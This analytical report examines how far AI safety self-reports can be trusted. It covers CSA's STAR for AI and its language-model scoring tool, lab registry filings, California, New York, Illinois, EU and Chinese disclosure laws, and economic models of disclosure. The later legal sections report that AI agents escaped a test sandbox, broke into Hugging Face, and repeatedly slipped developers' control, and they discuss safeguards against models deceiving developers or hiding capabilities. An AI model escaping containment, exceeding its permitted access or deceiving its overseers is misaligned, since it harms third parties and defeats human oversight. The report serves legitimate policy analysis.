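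Microsoft and Zendesk, a maker of customer service software, were the first two companies to reach Level 2, and they did so under the original requirements. In the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announcement, Zendesk's chief trust officer said Level 2 gave customers "clear, independently validated assurance" of how the company manages AI. That fairly describes the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a customer who wants to rely on a particular answer would still need the audit report to find out whether the auditor tested that control.

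### How Valid-AI-ted scores an answer

The Alliance introduced Valid-AI-ted for its cloud questionnaire in June 2025 and extended it to the AI-CAIQ that November. A language model compares the company's answers with the Alliance's guidance on how to implement and audit each control. The company receives a private report with scores for each question and domain, and suggestions for improvement. If the overall result is good enough, the company gets the badge, which the Alliance says means that the self-assessment met its benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity".

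The announcement mentions a "passing score" but does not give the number. Companies may publicise their own results, as RegScale, a compliance software company, did with its score of 97.7 per cent on the cloud questionnaire. Companies with high scores have the most reason to publicise them, so the published scores are probably higher than is typical.

Companies that fail can try again. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's (2025) terms for the cloud version, members use the service free and can submit as often as they like, while non-members normally pay $595 and can revise and resubmit up to 10 times. Only the company receives the graded reports, so a customer who sees a badge can't tell how many attempts the company needed. The customer also can't tell whether a company that resubmitted had changed its practices, for example by starting to review its audit policy every year, or had only rewritten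 its answers.

Calling this procedure "validation" overstates what it can do. In the audit policy example, a language model has good grounds to mark down the answer about industry best practice, because it is vague. But if the March review never took place, the model has no grounds to mark down the answer about it, because a true answer would read exactly the same. At most, the model might notice that the answer contradicts something elsewhere on the form. A company that invents specific, consistent details can therefore outscore an honest company that writes badly. Companies can also use language models to write their answers, which makes fluent detail easy to produce.

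The company chooses what evidence, if any, to attach, so Valid-AI-ted isn't verification. It is closer to a disclosure score, which the Hiroshima registry lacks. It goes further than the OECD's completeness check because it rates the quality of an answer as well as checking that one was given.

In its announcement, the Alliance accurately calls Valid-AI-ted an "automated quality check", but it also says the tool provides assurance that the self-assessment "achieved a robust security baseline". A model that reads only a company's answers can establish that the company described a robust baseline, but not that it has one. The announcement's headline called the service "AI-assisted auditing", and in the trade press, Campus Technology's *New Cloud Security Auditing Tool Utilizes AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* repeated the idea.

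### The case for automated scoring

The Alliance has a good practical argument for the tool. It says the answers in Level 1 self-assessments for cloud services "vary widely" in quality, and that customers had to work out for themselves what they meant. Reavis (2025), the Alliance's chief executive, argues in *Valid-AI-ted* that a language model can apply one standard across a registry of more than 4,000 assessments. He writes that companies get comments on each control within minutes, whereas manual spot checks take weeks. He also wants buyers to be able to filter the registry by score, and companies to compare themselves with others of their size or in their industry.

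Clearer answers have some value even when nobody verifies them, because a customer can write a specific claim into a contract or ask for the document behind it. Both are hard to do with a vague claim like "we follow industry best practice". Unlimited resubmission also makes sense if the purpose is to help companies improve. A company that learns from its report that it has no procedure for some control may create one.

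But the Alliance's complaint about uneven quality concerns how well companies answered, not how often their answers were false. Companies could write better answers without giving fewer false ones. If buyers begin to filter by score, companies will also have a stronger commercial reason to work on their wording. Filers in the Hiroshima registry feared this kind of pressure from rankings.

The Alliance could test whether self-assessment scores reflect companies' security practices. Companies at Level 2 have both a score and an outside audit, so researchers could check whether auditors find fewer faults at companies with higher scores. A strong relationship would give customers a reason to treat the score as evidence of good practices, not just well-written answers. The test would work better if it included companies that failed at first as well as those that passed, and the Alliance holds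 those scores too.

When Reavis launched Valid-AI-ted, it scored only questionnaires. His long-term aim was for the registry to use live evidence, collected continuously from audit logs and the settings of a company's computer systems, with Valid-AI-ted applying the rules to it. For some controls, this would come much closer to verification. A log could show, for example, that someone opened and changed the audit policy in March. But the company would still decide which systems to connect, and a log entry can't show that anyone reviewed the policy thoroughly.

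### Which AI companies have filed

Few companies seem to have reached Level 2 in its first months. Microsoft and Zendesk did so at the launch, and Andesite, an AI security company, became the third in January 2026, if BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* (2026) is right. The Alliance's large totals don't show how many AI entries there are. Reavis gave his figure of more than 4,000 assessments before STAR for AI existed, and the "over 3,400" in the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* refers to the cloud programme that STAR for AI builds on.

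The leading model developers appear in the registry, but mostly not with answers to the AI questionnaire:

- **Anthropic** has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, dated 21 October 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed it as a partner entry at the start of December 2026, with no AI-CAIQ.
- **OpenAI** filed the older cloud questionnaire for its API and its ChatGPT products for organisations in June 2025. By August 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) marked it "Deprecated", and the listing contained no AI-CAIQ.
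- **Google** was the first company to earn a Valid-AI-ted badge, in August 2025, but it did so for Google Cloud and on the cloud questionnaire, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025).
- **Microsoft** reached Level 2 of STAR for AI. The executive who spoke for it at the launch works on Microsoft 365, its office software, so the entry may cover products of that kind more than the models underneath them.

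Anthropic's certificate is stronger evidence than a self-assessment in one respect, because an outside body issued it. But a certificate does not contain the company's answers on individual controls, so a customer who reads that Anthropic is "in the STAR Registry" and looks for those answers there will not find them.

The registry usefully labels OpenAI's entry "Deprecated", which means that OpenAI did not update the assessment within its validity period. The Alliance adds that this does not necessarily indicate non-compliance. A dated warning like this takes little work to produce and requires no judgement about whether the old answers were true. It would also suit the out-of-date reports on the OECD's list.

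Most of the known AI-CAIQ filers, such as Zendesk and OneShield, sell products that use AI. Security Boulevard complained in May 2026 that companies selling security tools for AI agents were conspicuously absent, although customers would want to hold them to the standards they sell. At least one had already filed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ClawSecure Security Platform* (2026) entry shows a Level 1 AI-CAIQ from March for a service that scans agents for security problems.

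The questionnaire also has gaps. According to Security Boulevard, the AI Controls Matrix does not yet fully address autonomous behaviour, uncontrolled escalation or the loss of human oversight. These risks matter a great deal for the most capable models, but a company could answer every question truthfully and well without revealing much about them.

In April 2026 the CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that grew out of the Alliance's work on AI safety, announced an addition to STAR for AI called the Catastrophic Risk Annex. The foundation planned to begin in June by writing controls for catastrophic risks, including limits on what an AI system may do by itself. It would then develop tests of whether the controls withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Trials with AI laboratories and other companies would follow, with registry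 entries due by the end of 2027. The tests are the most promising part of the plan, because a company that reports a limit on its agents would have to show that the limit still works under attack.

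## What changes when the law requires the report?

The Hiroshima registry and STAR for AI are voluntary, and a company that files a false report there risks little more than losing its listing. Laws in California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China require certain companies to report on their safety practices and penalize some false statements. But under most of these laws, companies still describe their own practices, and under several, they send the most informative documents to a government office instead of publishing them.

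| Regime | Who must file or publish | What the public can see | Who checks the substance | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, with more duties for large ones | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model, with redactions | No routine check; the Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same developers | The same documents, and a list of registered developers | A state office, with help from a university centre | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for false registration details |
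| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same developers | Similar documents and, later, redacted audit reports | An independent auditor every year, from 2028 | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| EU high-risk database, from December 2027 in practice | Providers of AI systems in sensitive fields, and public bodies that use them | Most entries | National authorities, usually after the system is on sale | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaching a provider's duties |
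| EU duties for general-purpose models | Providers of the models | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of the safety documents | The EU's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| China's algorithm filing system | Providers of services that can sway public opinion | Basic details of each algorithm | The internet regulator | Loss of the filing, and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases |

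### California: publish a framework and comply with it

SB 53 covers "frontier" models, whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, have the heaviest duties, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). Meta and xAI, neither of which has filed a Hiroshima report, probably exceed both thresholds. Most Hiroshima filers fall far below both thresholds.

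The core duties are in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework on ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using the model inside the company. The statute lets the developer decide the substance of its framework on each subject. For example, a developer must describe how it sets its thresholds but may set them wherever it likes.

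Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, this contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may put all this in a system card, so the law mainly requires what companies with detailed cards already do. It still requires more than the Hiroshima form, which lets a filer name its metrics without giving any results. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, much as it could under the Seoul commitments.

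The public sees only part of this information. Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The same office receives reports of critical safety incidents. From 2027 it will publish an annual account of these reports, but only in anonymous and aggregated form, according to DLA Piper (2025). Customers therefore won't be able to tell from it which developers had incidents.

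SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither ban mentions where the statement appears, so the law's wording also covers what a frontier developer writes in a voluntary registry. If a frontier developer falsely told the OECD that it tests every model for help with biological weapons, the OECD could at most drop it from the brand page, while California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

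Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so a false answer about watermarks or privacy would normally fall outside the ban. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators amended the bill to add that exemption and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The exemption is still stricter than the OECD's attestation, which covers only what the filer knows. If a manager signs a report without asking the engineers, a court could find that relying on guesswork was unreasonable, even if the manager was sincere.

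### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks after it took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI had released it without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

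OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It had included this explanation in the model's system card. OpenAI's tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that these tests could not settle the matter, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

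Anyone can read the framework and judge what it required, but it is much harder for an outsider to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because the evidence consists of OpenAI's own tests and its staff's opinions of them. The statute's good-faith exemption may also help OpenAI less than it seems to. It protects statements, so it could cover OpenAI's claim to have complied, but the separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption. Against a charge of breaching that duty, OpenAI would need to be right about what the framework meant or what the law counts as compliance.

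A large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That duty probably applied to OpenAI if the explanation in its system card narrowed a promise, but did not apply if the explanation only clarified what the framework had always meant. A developer that writes its own rules can easily present a narrowed promise as a clarification.

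The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty seems to have become public. Whoever is right, the dispute shows the value of publication, because a small watchdog group could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card within days of the release.

### New York adds a register, and Illinois an auditor

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register by that date, and the state opened its registration portal in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). After that date, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing.

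The register is only partly public and contains nothing about safety. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer gives every name under which it does business, its addresses, its major owners and three contacts for officials. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed. It must withhold the contact details, which suggests that it may publish the rest, but the statute guarantees only the list. The filing would settle questions like the one raised by OpenAI's two names in the Hiroshima registry, but it wouldn't show how OpenAI tests its models.

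That information comes from the framework and transparency reports, which developers publish separately. New York and California require identical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so a company can use the same documents in both states. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and has higher penalties for repeat violations. Only New York State can enforce the RAISE Act, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

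New York also plans something closer to verification. A new state office, DIGIT, will review developers' frameworks with help from a research centre at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The centre will also evaluate advanced AI systems independently. Reviewers can tell from a framework whether a policy is weak or vague, but not whether the company ignores it. The evaluations could reveal more, depending on how much access the centre gets to the models and to company records. DIGIT will also publish an annual report summarising the incidents reported to it and its observations on the safety of frontier models, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

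Illinois goes furthest. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, it became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish each audit report with suitable redactions and send copies to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. They must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards (Hoodline, *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat*, 2026).

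Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification. An auditor with access to test logs could establish whether a developer ran the tests in its framework, which no reader of the Hiroshima registry can do. However, the developer still chooses the auditor and writes the framework, and it can easily comply with a vague one. The audits' usefulness will depend a good deal on whether auditors report vagueness as a fault, which nobody will know before 2028.

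### Europe: an open database and closed safety files

The EU's AI Act contains two different reporting duties. The public one covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. Article 49 requires a provider to register itself and its system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. Public authorities that use these systems must register too.

Under Annex VIII, a provider of a high-risk system submits names and addresses, the system's purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, its instructions for use, and a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. McKernon and colleagues were therefore a little harsh to call the database mainly a contact directory. But for most kinds of high-risk system, the provider assesses conformity itself, with no outside body, so the declaration is a self-report. It still has legal consequences,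 because national authorities can later demand the technical documents behind it and order the provider to correct or withdraw the system.

Article 71 makes most of the database public, with considerable exceptions. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read, and entries for critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Outsiders will therefore learn least about some of the systems that states use on people who can't choose another supplier.

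The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Most of the database concerns systems whose deadline the Omnibus moved from August 2026 to December 2027, a postponement covered in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A later deadline, August 2028, applies to AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Few providers are likely to register before they have to.

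The Omnibus also changed what providers file when they claim an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in a sensitive field is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk. A recruitment tool that only converts CVs to a common layout might qualify, because the task is narrow and clerical. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, and the Commission had proposed that they no longer have to register that decision. Legislators kept the registration duty but simplified the information required, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They were right to keep it, because a rival, a journalist or a regulator can challenge a doubtful exemption only if they know that the company has claimed one. However, a shorter entry gives them less information on which to base a challenge.

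The other duty covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, and unlike the first, it lets providers keep most of the information private. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model and to give the documents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents under Article 55, but the Act does not require them to publish the results.

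Many providers show compliance through a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to comply with the Act.

The AI Office may hold much better evidence than any registry. It can demand more documents, evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, fine a provider that supplies misleading information. This helps a hospital or bank choosing a model only if the AI Office acts and says so publicly.

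### Where Hiroshima reports fit in

A Hiroshima report satisfies none of these European duties, but it draws on much of the same material. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form with the AI Act and its code of practice in June 2026. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), an article on the OECD's website, reports that 80 per cent of the form's questions concern matters that the EU rules cover. Of these, 58 per cent align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of all the questions.

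Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company can reuse its EU evidence when it fills in the Hiroshima form. This makes filing less work, and it may make the answers more accurate, since a company that has prepared documents for a regulator has already had to find out what its engineers do. Because the EU files are not public, a company's Hiroshima report may be the fullest account of some practices that outsiders can read.

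But the overlap does not mean that anyone has checked the Hiroshima report. A company could describe a modest testing programme accurately to the AI Office and more flatteringly to the OECD. The AI Office is well placed to notice the difference because it can read both reports, but the OECD's procedure does not include comparing them. As a simple improvement, the Hiroshima form could ask filers which answers rest on documents that a regulator has also received, so that readers know which claims a company had least reason to embellish.

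### China: a detailed filing with a short public entry

China's algorithm filing system has the widest gap between what a company submits and what the public sees. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have applied to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching such a service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the provider uses it, a self-assessment report and a separate text intended for publication. Later rules extended this duty to services that generate text, images and other content. Providers of public generative AI services that can sway opinion must also undergo a security assessment.

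The public list gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, a brief statement of its purpose and a filing number. It does not include the self-assessment, so a reader can confirm that a chatbot's provider has filed but can't see what risks the provider identified or whether the regulator questioned its account. The filing number is roughly equivalent to the OECD's logo, except that the company had to apply for it.

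Providers that obtain a filing by submitting false material can lose it, and in serious cases face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). The fine matters little to a large company, but the regulator can also order it to suspend updates to its service. Providers probably have good reason to be truthful with the regulator, because it can inspect them. They have less reason to worry about the public, who can't see the report to check it. The system is also designed largely to control content and public opinion, so even an accurate self-assessment might contain little information about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

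### How laws against deception reach a voluntary report

Existing US law can already punish a false AI safety claim. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and the ban applies even if the company volunteered the claim. The agency has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in a self-certified privacy scheme, which is similar to making a false registry entry.

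The FTC could do little about the word "rigorous" in OpenAI's 2025 Hiroshima answer on testing, but it could build a case on the number of outside testers if that number were false. The agency would still need to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is difficult if few of them read the registry. A badge on a sales page is easier to challenge, because the company put it there to influence buyers.

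The FTC has already applied section 5 to claims about AI. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, of advertising its product as free of racial and gender bias without evidence. The company agreed to an order against further misrepresentation but paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

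State laws can cost companies more, and state officials have moved faster against OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Officials turned to older laws instead. In August, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have broken consumer protection law.

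California sued on 16 November under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the misconduct, and a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

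OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Florida has also sued OpenAI, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, and accuses it of falsely assuring them that the product was safe (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

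If California wins on the deception claim, companies will have to treat general assurances about testing as a financial risk. A Hiroshima report contains dozens of such assurances, dated and under the company's name, so it would be useful evidence for a prosecutor. That gives company lawyers a reason to edit the report carefully, which could make it better or worse.

### Which weaknesses a legal duty removes

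The clearest gain is that the largest developers must now publish reports and keep them current, whereas nine Hiroshima filers had let theirs lapse by late November. SB 53 requires an annual review of the framework and a published reason for each material change, which also makes it harder for companies to quietly rewrite their web pages. The section does not require them to keep old versions online, however, so someone else has to archive them. The gain is also limited to a handful of companies, so a hospital that buys an AI tool from a firm with 50 employees is no better informed than before.

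Lying also becomes riskier, although the American fines are small. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for the heavier duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The power to compel evidence may matter more. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's Attorney General it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 cyberattacks, and the figure is OpenAI's own. But a company is much more likely to disclose such a number to an official with a subpoena than to volunteer it on a form.

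The law does less to prevent vagueness and may make it worse. A company that must comply with whatever it publishes has a reason to promise little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 to Nolan as a very low floor that requires a developer to adopt a safety plan of its choice and not to violate it or lie about it, but lets the developer change it. Four leading developers have weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to a Future of Life Institute index that KQED cites. Competition could explain this just as well as legal caution. California's law allows such changes as long as the developer publishes them with a justification. A regulator could limit vagueness by setting minimum content for a framework, such as numerical thresholds and named tests, but the three states have so far left these to developers.

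A legal duty to report also does not make the report true. A false statement will stand until someone gives an investigator a reason to look, unless it falls within Illinois's future audits or whatever the AI Office and New York's new centre choose to examine. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a watchdog group provided that reason using two public documents, and in the Hugging Face case, the victim of an attack did. Employees are better placed than either to recognise a false statement, and SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers. But employees can do so only if the company's claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

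## When have unchecked self-reports proved reliable in other fields?

Factories have long reported their own pollution, and nursing homes have long reported their own staffing. Economists have worked out when readers should believe such reports, and researchers have since compared reports from several industries with other evidence.

### When silence counts as bad news

Suppose five developers differ in how carefully they test their models, and buyers who saw their test records would score them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer can show its records or withhold them, but can't forge them. If all five withhold them, buyers assume each developer is average, which is a 3. The developers with a 4 and a 5 therefore gain by showing their records. Once they do, buyers know the other three score between 1 and 3 and assume a 2, so the developer with a 3 shows its records too. The average of the remaining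 two is 1.5, so the developer with a 2 does the same. Only the developer with a 1 still withholds its records, and buyers can infer its score.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman derived it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom derived it separately in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds about his product to be unfavourable.

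If unravelling worked for AI registries, nobody would need to make reporting compulsory, because readers would assume that a missing report or a blank box hid poor practices. But unravelling requires that buyers can verify what a developer discloses, that they know it has something to disclose, and that disclosure has few drawbacks. A developer might withhold good test results because they would help someone misuse the model, or because a large customer would use the details to bargain harder. Unless buyers can rule out such reasons, they can't conclude that a developer that withholds information has poor practices.

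Buyers must also be suspicious enough of silence, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. A second player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first players mostly behaved as the theory assumes, revealing high numbers and withholding low ones. But many of the second players guessed too high when the first player said nothing, unless they had repeatedly received feedback.

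The first players predicted the others' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more. Buyers who check AI suppliers for a living may be more suspicious than players in a laboratory. But the players knew the exact rules and the range of possible numbers. Readers of the Hiroshima registry don't know what a company left out, and they usually don't find out whether their past guesses about it were right, so they have little chance to learn.

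### When anyone can claim anything

The developers in the example could not forge their records, but a company can write whatever it likes on a registry form. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much a listener can learn from cheap talk depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from the listener's.

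In the standard example, a company's true quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company wants readers to overestimate its quality by some amount *b*. Readers know this and discount what they hear. The company can then send at most *N* distinct messages that readers will believe, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

If *b* is 0.05, a fairly small exaggeration, *N* is 3, so the company can credibly place itself in one of three bands: below about 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, or above 0.47. It can't credibly be more specific, because a company near the top of one band would always be tempted to claim a little more. The highest band is by far the widest, so a claim of high quality is less precise than an admission of low quality. This fits the earlier point that readers of the Hiroshima reports should give more weight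 to admitted shortcomings. Once *b* reaches 0.25, only one band is left, and readers learn nothing from the company's message.

Many companies want the best possible reputation whatever their practices, a greater conflict of interest than in the example. If their claims were pure cheap talk, readers should ignore them. In practice, companies have some reasons not to lie. An employee may contradict the report, a customer may sue, and many people dislike signing something untrue. The value of a report therefore depends on how many companies these reasons keep honest.

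A missing report is also weaker evidence of poor practices when nobody checks the reports, because a developer with poor practices could easily file a flattering one. Meta and xAI have not filed Hiroshima reports. Readers can infer from this that the two companies chose not to take part, but only a little about how they test their models.

### How often a report would be true

Suppose 60 per cent of developers have a certain practice, such as using independent testers, and all of them report it. Of the remaining 40 per cent, a share *f* report it falsely. The probability that a given report is true is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*f*). For 100 developers, the numbers work out as follows:

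| Share of developers without the practice that claim it (*f*) | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 36 | 62.5% |

A registry can contain mostly true reports and still give readers almost no new information. A reader who knows that 60 per cent of developers have a practice can assume a 60 per cent chance that any one of them has it, without seeing the registry. If nine in ten of the developers without the practice falsely report having it, reading a developer's report raises that chance by only 2.5 percentage points.

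The result also depends on honest developers filing. If half of the 60 developers with the practice report it, and half of the 40 without it claim it, there are 30 true claims and 20 false ones. A claim is then true 60 per cent of the time, which is what the reader would have assumed without the report. A report is informative only if developers with a practice claim it more often than developers without it.

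Reports of rare practices are more vulnerable to false claims. If only 20 per cent of developers have a practice, and half of the rest claim it, two-thirds of the claims are false. Companies may be less willing to invent a demanding practice than a common one, which would partly offset this. Nobody has measured *f* for an AI registry, so these figures illustrate how much the reliability of reports depends on *f* and don't measure the honesty of filers.

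Whether a company lies should depend on what it gains and what it risks. Suppose a false claim is worth 100 to a company and the penalty if caught is 1,000. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the chance of being caught is above 10 per cent. More generally, for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain, the chance of being caught must exceed the gain divided by the penalty.

This condition is hard for AI registries to meet. Even if detection were certain, a company that used a false claim to win a $5 million contract, and kept it, would still profit after paying California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation. If the only penalty is removal from a list, a company loses at most what the listing was worth to it, so detection would have to be nearly certain to deter false claims. Bad publicity adds to the penalty and may be the larger part of it for a well-known developer.

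The condition also assumes that the company knows its claim is false. A manager who misunderstands what the engineers do isn't weighing a gain against a penalty. A penalty could still give managers a reason to ask the engineers before they sign.

### Voluntary schemes that attracted weak performers

The American chemical industry tried self-reporting on a large scale after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In October 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

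Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment and sent it to the association. No outsider had to verify it. The codes also required companies to take certain actions but not to achieve specific results. For example, companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose how much to reduce. A company could truthfully report a waste-reduction programme that consisted of using less office paper.

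King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They used data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme began, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual pollution was above or below that.

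Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. So were large companies, those with well-known names and those in dirtier parts of the industry, all of which had more to gain from a better reputation. Members did not improve faster than non-members after the programme started, and in one set of models they improved more slowly. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme had made members worse, though more confident that it had not made them better.

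Pollution across the industry, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, but the pace of reduction increased mostly among companies outside Responsible Care. In King and Lenox's company-level estimates, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, against about 2 points for members. One explanation they offer is that outside pressure shifted to companies without the programme's protection. A newspaper reader in 1996 who saw only the industry-wide fall could have mistaken it for evidence that the programme worked.

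The study's models explain only a small part of the differences between companies, and members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also did not test whether the signed self-assessments were accurate, and all of them could have been, because the codes demanded so little. They found that membership was no guide to performance, which would have mattered more to a customer choosing a supplier than whether the forms were correct.

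*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how self-regulation schemes can go wrong. Poor performers may join to hide among better companies (adverse selection), and members may stop making an effort once they have joined (moral hazard).

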